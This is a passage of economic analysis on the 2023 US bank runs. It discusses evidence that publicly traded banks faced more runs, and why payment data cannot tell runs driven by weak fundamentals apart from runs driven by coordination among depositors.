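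Cipriani and colleagues' evidence on public information is more useful for the theory. About 7.5 percent of banks with publicly traded shares suffered a run, compared with 1 percent of the others, and the difference remained after controlling for the balance sheet. On 10 March, outflows were concentrated in the hours after regulators announced the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The June 2026 revision still lists coordination through public signals among the causes. But depositors may have taken a falling share price as a sign that the bank was weak, or as a sign that other depositors were about to leave. Payment records can't separate the two explanations, because the wire transfer is the same in either case.
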